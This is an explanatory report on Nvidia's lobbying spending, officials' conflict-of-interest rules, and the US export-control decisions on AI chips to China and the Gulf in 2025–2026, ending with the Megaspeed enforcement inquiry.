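Until recently Nvidia did little lobbying under its own name. It often preferred to work through trade associations, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). The registration for its in-house team took effect on March 31, 2025, and the team reported $4.97 million in lobbying for that year, according to Pritchard's *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026).

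The quarterly amounts below come mainly from Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, the tracking sites Legis1 and Quiver Quantitative, and NVIDIA's own filing for early 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Period | Nvidia's lobbying costs |
|---|---|
| January–September 2024 | At least $480,000 on chip trade policy |
| January–March 2025 | Just under $1 million |
| April–June 2025 | About $0.6 million (what remains of the year's total) |
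| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million |

From 2025 on, these figures cover all of Nvidia's lobbying, including on energy, antitrust and research funding, and the filings don't show how much it spent lobbying on export controls.

The totals may also leave out some lobbying of BIS. In its early 2026 filing, NVIDIA chose an accounting method that uses definitions from the tax code. For lobbying that does not concern legislation, the tax code counts only contacts with the most senior executive officials, broadly the president, White House staff, cabinet secretaries and their immediate deputies. BIS's Kessler, an under secretary, ranks lower, so the $1.29 million may not include the cost of lobbying him about a chip rule.

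Nvidia's lobbying spending is not especially high for its industry. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), more than Nvidia reported for all of 2025. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) calculated that eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia reported spending equal to about 6 percent of that total over the same months. But spending is a poor measure of access, since a phone call between a chief executive and the president costs almost nothing.

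The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' main trade group, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms. That was the most in its history, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), an article based largely on CBS News reporting.

### The $10.5 million figure

On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a "nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort" to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Teter is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and helped direct its lobbying. The figure therefore describes an industry campaign, and Nvidia did not necessarily pay for all of it.

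Public filings account for only about $6.8 million of the money, with $4.97 million from Nvidia and $1.8 million from SIA for 2025. Pritchard could not trace the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. It might include other years or other companies. It might also count some fees twice, because a company includes what it pays outside firms in its own total and those firms report the same money as income. The $6.8 million itself overstates lobbying on China sales, since both organizations also lobby on other subjects.

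CBS News's report on Teter's access is harder to check. Three sources said he spoke to top officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day. Teter is not among the five lobbyists named in Nvidia's filings from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. His absence does not prove a violation, because he may have spent less than 20 percent of his working time on lobbying, and calls about investigations or confidential license applications may not have counted as lobbying. Only phone records and calendars could settle the matter, and Nvidia does not have to publish either.

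### How companies reach officials

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade association, can oppose a bill on behalf of the whole industry, so that no single company has to. On September 5, 2025, it wrote to congressional leaders against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. In the letter, *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025), SIA called the bill an "unprecedented expansion" of export controls and complained that the bill's supporters had bypassed committee review.

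A trade group's common position can hide disagreements about who set it. According to Turner, a former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the group to fight stricter controls on sales to China. That is one unnamed person's view, and a trade group would normally represent the interests of a member as large as Nvidia. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) describes its lobbying as a way to advance the long-term interests of the company and its shareholders.

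In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, some shareholders asked Nvidia to expand its lobbying disclosure. They pointed out that Cisco, Intel, Qualcomm and Salesforce already report how much of their trade association payments goes to lobbying.

When BIS invites comments on a rule, companies can send comment letters explaining where a threshold is badly drawn or what a requirement would cost them. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts these letters because they are part of a public proceeding. BIS normally posts them without the parts that a company has marked as confidential. They are the only channel in which outsiders can usually read a company's arguments and compare them with the government's answer.

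Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met President Trump in Washington in early December 2025 to argue against the GAIN AI Act, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Lawmakers kept the measure out of the annual defense bill that week, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a massive win for the company. Any link between the meeting and the outcome is an inference. SIA had been fighting the bill for three months, and the White House was also lobbying against it.

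Other companies also court the president. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described a common approach of spending record amounts on lobbying, visiting the White House and flattering the president.

Official trips let executives talk with both the president and foreign buyers. Huang and other business leaders joined Trump in Riyadh in May 2025, when Nvidia announced a large chip sale to Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state. Conversations on such a trip don't appear on any lobbying form unless a registered lobbyist takes part.

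**Donations and honors.** Registered companies and their lobbyists must also report twice a year on their political donations, gifts to presidential inaugural committees and spending on events that honor senior officials. SIA honored Lutnick at an event in March, according to Turner, so its share of the costs should appear in such a report. Executives who aren't lobbyists don't file these reports, though campaign finance law may require the recipients of their gifts to disclose them. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. Huang's attendance does not show that he or Nvidia paid, and the administration restricted the H20 that same month.

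Nvidia disclosed in its filing that four of its five in-house lobbyists had held senior government jobs. One worked at the White House and the US trade representative's office, and another worked for Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House committee that oversees export controls. Turner counts 34 lobbyists, up from 4 in 2022, which presumably includes people at outside firms. One such firm took on Nvidia as a client in August 2025, and its entry in the US Senate's database describes the work in a single sentence about semiconductor trade and AI.

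Federal law permanently bars former executive branch officials from lobbying the government over a specific case they handled, such as a particular company's license. It usually does not bar them from lobbying on a general chip rule they helped write. However, senior officials must wait a year before contacting their old department about anything.

A company that hires a politician's former aide as a lobbyist may still not win that politician's support. Nvidia lobbyist David Shahoulian spent years as an aide to Representative Zoe Lofgren, who in December 2026 asked for an investigation of the administration's conflicts of interest involving Nvidia.

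### Lobbying for tighter controls

Some companies lobby for stricter chip controls, and one of them, Anthropic, now spends more on lobbying than Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic spent about $1.95 million of that, while Nvidia spent $1.25 million. Anthropic has publicly supported tighter limits on chip sales to China, and an executive at a lobbying firm said its spending was concentrated on export controls and safety standards.

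Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls. It competes with Chinese AI developers who want the same chips, and in June 2026 BIS restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter. The company's total lobbying spending does not show how much went to keeping chips out of China and how much to lifting the restrictions on its own models.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second. This implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures above add up to only $4.4 million, so the counts were evidently made with different methods. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim does not fit the dispute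 over chip exports, though it may describe AI policy as a whole.

Hardly any companies publicly backed the earlier export controls, but by December 2025 some of the largest technology companies also supported new limits, according to the Washington Post opinion piece *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Chips had been scarce for years, and a law that put American customers first would have helped any American company trying to buy them.

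Think tanks and other nonprofits influence chip policy mostly through reports, articles and congressional testimony, none of which counts as a lobbying contact. Many are charities, which can do only limited lobbying and generally don't have to publish their donors' names. So someone reading a think tank's paper on chip controls may not be able to find out whether a company with an interest in those controls helped pay for it.

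### The rules on officials' investments

Lobbying is more troubling if the official being lobbied could profit from the decision. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, an executive branch official commits a crime by taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" that the official knows will directly and predictably affect their finances. The ban also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child or an organization the official helps run. A license application or an investigation of one customer is clearly a particular matter. A rule aimed at the handful of companies that design advanced AI chips probably is too, but broad economic policy is not.

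An official with such an interest can sell it, step aside from the matter (recusal) or obtain a waiver. To grant a waiver, the person who appointed the official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The public can request copies of waivers. A recusal may leave no public document, because officials often don't have to record each case they avoid. Officials don't have to take any of these steps for small holdings, including up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in a company that is a party to the matter.

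Senior officials must disclose their assets every year and report most stock trades over $1,000 within 45 days. They give values in ranges instead of exact amounts.

The president must also make these disclosures and may not trade on inside information. But 18 U.S.C. § 202(c) exempts the president and vice president from the conflict-of-interest ban, so a president can lawfully own Nvidia stock while deciding what Nvidia may export, without a waiver.

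### The disputed holdings

Lutnick owned the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald before he became commerce secretary. He has since transferred his ownership to trusts that benefit his adult children, according to American Oversight. Two of those children, Brandon and Kyle Lutnick, are chair and vice-chair of the firm's four-member board.

The criminal ban in § 208 covers the interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children. If Lutnick kept no stake, a decision that raised the value of Cantor's Nvidia shares could benefit his family without breaking § 208. He would not have to list his adult children's assets in his own disclosures either. Separate regulations tell officials to consider stepping aside when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, but for relatives outside the household, these rules apply mainly when the relative is or represents a party to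 the case.

House Democrats are investigating whether Cantor's Nvidia holdings influenced Lutnick's decisions. On December 2, 2026, Lofgren asked the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) to examine the same question (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026). Lofgren also wants to know whether Lutnick gave Cantor nonpublic information about Nvidia or export controls, and whether the department tracks the investments of officials who work on export controls. These questions are not findings, and Cantor's ownership of Nvidia shares would not by itself show that the shares influenced any decision. When questions about Cantor arose in 2025, a Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick had fully complied with his ethics agreement on divestment and recusal.

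President Trump's disclosures show repeated purchases of Nvidia stock during his second term, including as much as $265,000 worth in September 2026, according to American Oversight. Lofgren asked the OIG to examine all Nvidia trades by the president and his immediate family over the previous 24 months, and whether their interests had influenced Commerce.

The disclosures show that the purchases took place, but not who chose them or why. In 2025 the administration said of Trump's investments in general that an outside financial institution managed them and that neither he nor his family had a role in running the portfolio. If that is true of the Nvidia purchases, it would rebut a charge of insider trading. Trump would still have a conflict of interest, because he can see in his own disclosures that he owns the stock.

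**White House advisers.** The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had kept hundreds of technology investments, many in companies connected with AI. Sacks had also argued for looser limits on chip exports. The White House had granted him waivers, and his spokeswoman said that the account of a conflict was false and that he had followed the ethics rules. The investments and waivers are documented, but they don't show that Sacks took his position on chips to profit from it, and many people without such investments took the same position.

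## How were the main chip decisions of 2025 and 2026 made?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, asked for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of a stronger chip, the H200. It also approved large sales to the Gulf and tightened the rules on Chinese companies that use American chips outside China. The administration published only two of these decisions as rules in the Federal Register, and BIS invited comments on only one. Much of what the public knows about the others comes from Nvidia, which must tell investors about anything that could seriously affect its business.

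### The H20: a private notice, a reversal and a price

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier American export limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). On April 9, 2025, American officials told the company that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, to other countries under American arms embargoes, or to companies headquartered in any of these countries. On April 14, they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia reported both messages in a securities filing, which the financial news site TipRanks quoted. According to the filing, the only reason officials gave was that a buyer might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

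The notice covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. The published tests use neither measure, relying instead on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS had in effect set a new technical standard by private notice. Designers of similar chips could read about the standard in Nvidia's filing but had no published rule to plan by. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

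In July the administration changed course. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump in Washington, and Nvidia then said it would restart H20 sales after receiving approval from the White House, according to Egypt Independent. Nvidia still needed licenses, but officials were now willing to grant some, so BIS had no rule to amend or put out for comment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that the H20 was part of a trade deal with China that also covered rare earth magnets. He argued that the United States should sell China enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

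The date of the first licenses is uncertain. Officials began reviewing applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the government started issuing licenses that month, but Nvidia told investors that the government started in August. Nvidia's date is probably right, since the company faces penalties for misleading investors, but the license records that would show the date are confidential.

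In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Egypt Independent traced the arrangement to a meeting between Huang and Trump. Nvidia described it more cautiously in a filing quoted in Capital Brief, writing that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent, but the government had not published a regulation requiring it. According to a second Fortune (2025) story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China.

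The arrangement involved little money at first. By late October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025). Fifteen percent of that is about $7.5 million. Beijing had restricted purchases, so Nvidia could not sell the chips even with American permission. It had earned about $650 million in one quarter from selling H20s to one customer outside China.

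### The H200 rule, read closely

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee. Huang had met him in Washington days before. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its six-page rule on January 15, 2026, and never opened it for comment, according to the rule's Federal Register entry.

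Those six pages give detailed criteria for which chips qualify. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000, which is more than four times the 4,800 threshold for the upper tier of control. Its total memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

The rule also sets out what an exporter must promise. The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it needs BIS's agreement to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished AI model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone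 not named in the application. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test a sample instead of each chip.

The main weakness is that much of the information about the buyer comes from the buyer, through an exporter who wants the sale. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", so a reader can't tell whether it will visit a data center or read a form.

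The cap on sales takes more work to understand. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes a limit on shipments, but the binding text sets the limit in terms of processing performance:

TPP sold to China and Macau ≤ 50% of the TPP sold to American customers since the chip's launch

For a single version of one chip, this amounts to counting chips. If an exporter had sold one million H200s to American customers since launch, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, and every two further American sales would allow one more. The exporter reports its American sales to BIS in a confidential application, so the public knows the ratio but can't work out the number of chips allowed.

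The fee that Trump announced is not in the rule, so a reader has to combine several documents to find it. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. Nvidia relies heavily on suppliers in Taiwan, so an H200 made there for a Chinese customer must enter the United States before it can go to China. At about the same time, the government raised tariffs on imported chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

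In its quarterly report of August 26, 2026, Nvidia explained that each H200 shipped under its licenses is subject to a 25 percent tariff on arrival in the United States, because the licenses require an inspection there. BIS describes the testing only as a way to confirm what the chips can do, but in practice it also makes the tariff payable. This lets the government charge for the sales without directly taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids.

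The rule does not make clear why the policy changed. BIS had refused most such sales on the ground that the chips could help China's military. In the new rule, it cites the need for American technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but it does not say what had changed about the military risk or why it set the ceiling at 21,000 and the cap at 50 percent. BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips under the ceiling, so officials may simply have set the ceiling to include products that companies wanted to sell.

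In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler stated that controls should change with technology and that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". To judge that reason, a reader would also need estimates of the benefit and the risk.

The only forecast BIS made in the rule was that it would receive 100 more license applications a year. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours, or 17 minutes per application. Its standard figure of 29.7 minutes would give 49.5 hours, and even that seems low for an application with so many certifications.

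The rule also leaves out the advice behind the decision, so readers can't tell whether the Defense, State and Energy departments supported it, or what intelligence officials thought China would do with the chips. Readers also can't predict who will get a license, because applicants who meet the conditions get only a case-by-case review, and the rule has no criteria for choosing between them.

Again, the public learned what happened next from Nvidia. In February 2026, the US government began granting licenses for "small amounts" of H200s to specific Chinese customers. Beijing restricted these purchases as well, and by August Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed. From late April to late July, sales under the program made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, or less than $890 million. The tariff on those sales would be at most about $220 million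 if customs valued the chips at their sale price. Nvidia has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

By November 17, 2026, Nvidia expected $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, assuming none from data center computing chips sold to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The details of its license applications became public through Mast two days later.

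### The Gulf approvals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia got their chips through individual licenses. In November 2025, six months after Nvidia announced the Humain sale in Riyadh, the Commerce Department said it had authorized Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. As is normal for a license, the department did not invite public comment.

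The announcement disclosed a quantity and two names, which is more than BIS normally releases about a license, but the conditions remain confidential. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who carried out the duties of Kessler's position during Trump's first term, praised this approach in the Bloomberg story that Transport Topics republished. Nikakhtar said Kessler had "threaded the needle" by replacing the Biden administration's planned country-by-country caps on chip exports with stricter requirements written into confidential licenses.

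The conditions on the Gulf licenses may well be stricter than the Biden administration's caps. Nvidia told its investors that the government had used license conditions to limit how foreign firms build large chip clusters and rent them out, though it did not name the countries. But outsiders can't read and debate the Gulf conditions as they could the caps, which were published in the Federal Register. They also can't check whether Humain or G42 is meeting its commitments.

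### The tightening of 2026

The next two decisions dealt with Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule merged this requirement into its worldwide one, which the Commerce Department then declined to enforce. This left it unclear whether the department had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

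The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The license requirement for these subsidiaries predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so it still applied despite the decision not to enforce that rule. BIS said it was responding to questions but did not name who had asked them. It also told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

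Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms might have sold an untold number of chips through the gap for over a year. The title overstates the evidence, since BIS did not admit that it had failed to enforce anything. Still, BIS would have had little reason to reassure data center operators if it thought none of them held such chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a later client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also described a lack of clarity since May 2025 about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied.

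Company accounts do not show how many chips were involved. From late April to late July 2026, Nvidia earned $7.9 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong, although few of its data center chips were reaching China. Part of that revenue came from gaming and workstation chips that need no license. Nvidia also assigns revenue by where its direct buyer is headquartered, and the end customer may be a different firm in another country. BIS does not publish a figure of its own.

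The second decision was an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS set out three main changes:

- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license.
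- Exporters also need a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in certain countries falls outside the controls.

The rule also formally repealed the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold for data centers is a total TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. About 570 chips at the H200 rule's ceiling would reach that threshold.

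BIS explained this rule more fully than the H200 rule. It argued that China could use rented computing power to train AI models for weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation, and that the new control extended the logic of existing controls. It also asked for comments by January 19, 2027, which gives data centers a chance to object before their 90 days run out in mid-February. BIS did not have to take comments on either rule, and it did not invite any when it loosened controls with the H200 rule.

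BIS explained the rule well, but it does not say who, if anyone, asked for one of the exemptions. That exemption lets data centers run "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what shoppers and social media users see next, without a license. BIS says these systems don't pose the same security threat, which is plausible. But the exemption is valuable to large Chinese retailers and social media companies and to the data centers that serve them.

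The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unusually open about who wrote its rule on remote access to American AI technology. Treasury and the National Security Council ordered the rule and wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order now has agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Treasury has no regular vote on chip licenses, and the press release does not explain why the department took the lead.

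The week before the rule, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer under investigation, and Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to that company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. These events may have affected the timing of the rule and who got credit for it, but they probably did not produce the idea, because the House had already passed a bill on remote access and the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called the rule "long-awaited".

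| Decision | Instrument | Published reasons | Known contacts beforehand | Chance to comment | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Private notice to Nvidia | Supercomputer risk, as relayed by Nvidia | Huang attended a Mar-a-Lago dinner that month | No | The notice and the evidence behind it |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Decisions on individual licenses | Officials' remarks about magnets and dependence on American technology | Huang met Trump that month | No | Buyers, quantities, departments' advice |
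| 15% of China revenue, August 2025 | Unpublished arrangement with Nvidia and AMD | None in a rule | Huang met Trump | No | Written terms, if any, and payments |
| H200 sales, December 2025 and January 2026 | Presidential announcement, final rule, separate tariff | Jobs, taxpayers, American technological leadership | Huang met Trump days earlier | No | Risk assessment, basis for the limits, buyers, quantities |
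| Gulf sales, 2025 | Individual licenses | Short official statement | Huang joined Trump in Riyadh in May | No | License conditions |
| Overseas subsidiaries, May 2026 | Guidance | Questions from unnamed parties | Those questions | No | Who asked, and how many chips had already gone out |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Interim final rule | Military and cyber risks, diversion | None reported | Yes, after it took effect | Origin of the exemptions, departments' advice |

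### Did lobbying cause the reversals?

Two decisions clearly favored Nvidia: allowing H20 sales to China again in July 2025 and opening the way for H200 sales there that December. Huang met Trump shortly before each. Nvidia has also hired new lobbyists, and CBS News reported that Teter frequently called officials, which adds to the suspicion that the company influenced the decisions.

Personal access also seems to matter at BIS. When chip companies complained about slow licenses, Kessler told them to call him to get one approved, according to the anonymous sources in the Transport Topics story. If that is accurate, companies whose executives can reach him by phone have an advantage, though a faster license is a much smaller favor than a new national policy on China.

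Huang met Trump so often that almost any chip decision would have come soon after a meeting, which weakens the timing as evidence of Nvidia's influence. His dinner at Mar-a-Lago did not prevent restrictions on the H20. Nvidia is also unlikely to have asked for a 25 percent tariff that it has to absorb. It may have accepted the tariff so that it could sell the chips, in which case its lobbying produced a compromise rather than the policy it wanted.

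Nvidia and the administration made similar arguments. On the August 2025 earnings call, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that "America's AI technology stack can be the world's standard", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Five months later, Kessler defended H200 sales as good for the American technology ecosystem. The similarity doesn't show whether Nvidia persuaded the officials or they already held this view, as the White House adviser David Sacks apparently did.

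Bargaining with China explains the July reversal better. Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets, and officials rarely say they traded away their own security controls. A later dispute showed how such a trade could work. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China restricted rare earths within days, citing the new rule, and the United States then suspended the rule as part of a truce. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

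One problem with this explanation is that China hardly wanted the chips. Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and then of the H200. If Chinese negotiators had fought for these concessions, their government would presumably have let companies buy the chips. Perhaps Beijing wanted the Americans to back down publicly more than it wanted the hardware, or changed its mind once Chinese chips improved. Bargaining also explains the H200 decision less well, because the truce was already in place when Trump made his announcement. He may have wanted to protect the truce before his next meetings with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, but that is a guess.

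The strategic argument for selling AI chips to China is that the United States should offer chips good enough to keep developers using Nvidia's, but not the best it has. Developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. But if the United States cuts them off, the argument goes, they will move to Chinese chips, improve the software for those chips, and help Chinese companies sell them around the world. Nvidia claims that its exclusion from China has already helped its competitors build larger communities of developers.

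The H200 rule fits this argument fairly well because it allows older chips, keeps the newest ones out and gives American customers priority. The tariff fits less well, because it makes the chips less profitable to sell. Roy (2026) also noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* on January 13, two days before the rule took effect, that Sacks was already saying China was "rejecting" the H200. The administration went ahead, though it had little to lose by leaving the offer open.

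The strategic argument can't explain by itself why the H20 decision changed in July 2025, because everything in it was equally true in April, when the government restricted the chip. Either someone made the argument more persuasively, which would point toward lobbying, or something else made officials more willing to accept it, which would point toward the trade talks.

Money may also have influenced these decisions. Trump cited the benefit to taxpayers, and the administration asked for a share of the revenue both times. In August 2025, it asked only after agreeing to allow H20 sales, so the money probably did not cause the first reversal. It could have mattered more in December, when the fee was part of the announcement.

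These explanations can all be partly right. On the present evidence, the trade talks best explain the July 2025 decision, because the responsible cabinet secretary gave them as a reason at the time. Huang's meeting with Trump probably shaped the 15 percent arrangement, since the reporting connects the two directly. The H200 decision is the hardest to explain, because lobbying, strategy and revenue all fit and no public document shows which mattered most. The evidence falls well short of showing that lobbying alone caused the reversals.

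Internal records, especially drafts, could settle more of this. If officials had already written most of the H200 policy before Huang's December meeting, the meeting did not cause it, though earlier lobbying still might have. If a limit such as the 50 percent cap first appeared in a paper from Nvidia, the company's influence would be hard to deny. BIS classed the H200 rule as significant, so the White House budget office should have logged any meetings with outsiders while it reviewed the draft, and checking that log would be an easy first step.

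Reviewers could test the bargaining explanation against the negotiators' papers, which should show whether China asked for the H20, whether the American side offered it, and what the United States got in return. If the papers never mention the chip, Lutnick's remark was probably a justification after the fact. To test the strategic argument, reviewers would look for analyses by BIS or the intelligence agencies of how Chinese developers would respond. An analysis written before the decision would suggest that officials took the argument seriously. If it was written afterward, it would look more like a defense of the decision.

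License data would allow a different test of whether access to officials matters. Access would clearly matter if companies whose executives had spoken to Kessler or Lutnick got approvals faster than companies with similar applications and no such contact. The H200 rule alone can't show this, because it helps AMD and any other company with a chip under the ceiling as well as Nvidia. The comparison would need the dates of applications, decisions and calls. BIS could supply the first two from its own system without naming any companies.

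## What does the Megaspeed case show about enforcement behind closed doors?

The government releases little information about license decisions, such as yearly totals, and even less about enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps open investigations secret, and officials normally don't announce when they drop a case, pause it or hand it to another department. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is a rare exception. Since November 2026, press leaks, a government statement and sworn testimony have each revealed part of it, though these accounts conflict in places.

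### What the public sees of an investigation

BIS agents can ask an exporter for records, inspect a buyer's premises abroad, and build a case for a fine. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so the most serious cases go to federal prosecutors. The public usually hears about a case when prosecutors unseal charges, BIS announces a penalty, or the government puts the company on the Entity List.

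The confidentiality rule in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers investigations for good reasons. A smuggler who learns of an inquiry can move servers and delete emails, and publicity would hurt a company that did nothing wrong.

But the same secrecy covers how officials handle the case. Outsiders see nothing when an inquiry is closed, whether BIS closed it because the evidence was thin or an official closed it because a well-connected company complained. A license applicant at least learns the outcome, while the target of an investigation may never know there was one.

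### The inquiry from 2024 to 2026

The official account is short. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated November 16, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the statement gives no date.

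Singapore had already begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described the next steps under oath on December 2, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, Teter learned in 2025 of a meeting at which Huang, two other Nvidia executives, Megaspeed's chief executive and a Megaspeed lawyer had discussed the Singapore investigation. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke with Megaspeed's chief executive and a lawyer for the company, and shortly afterward with Kessler, the head of BIS.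 Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who told him that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

The *New York Times* had reported a similar contact on November 9, relying mainly on unnamed officials. According to the summary of that story in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter told the agents by email in August 2025 that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved.

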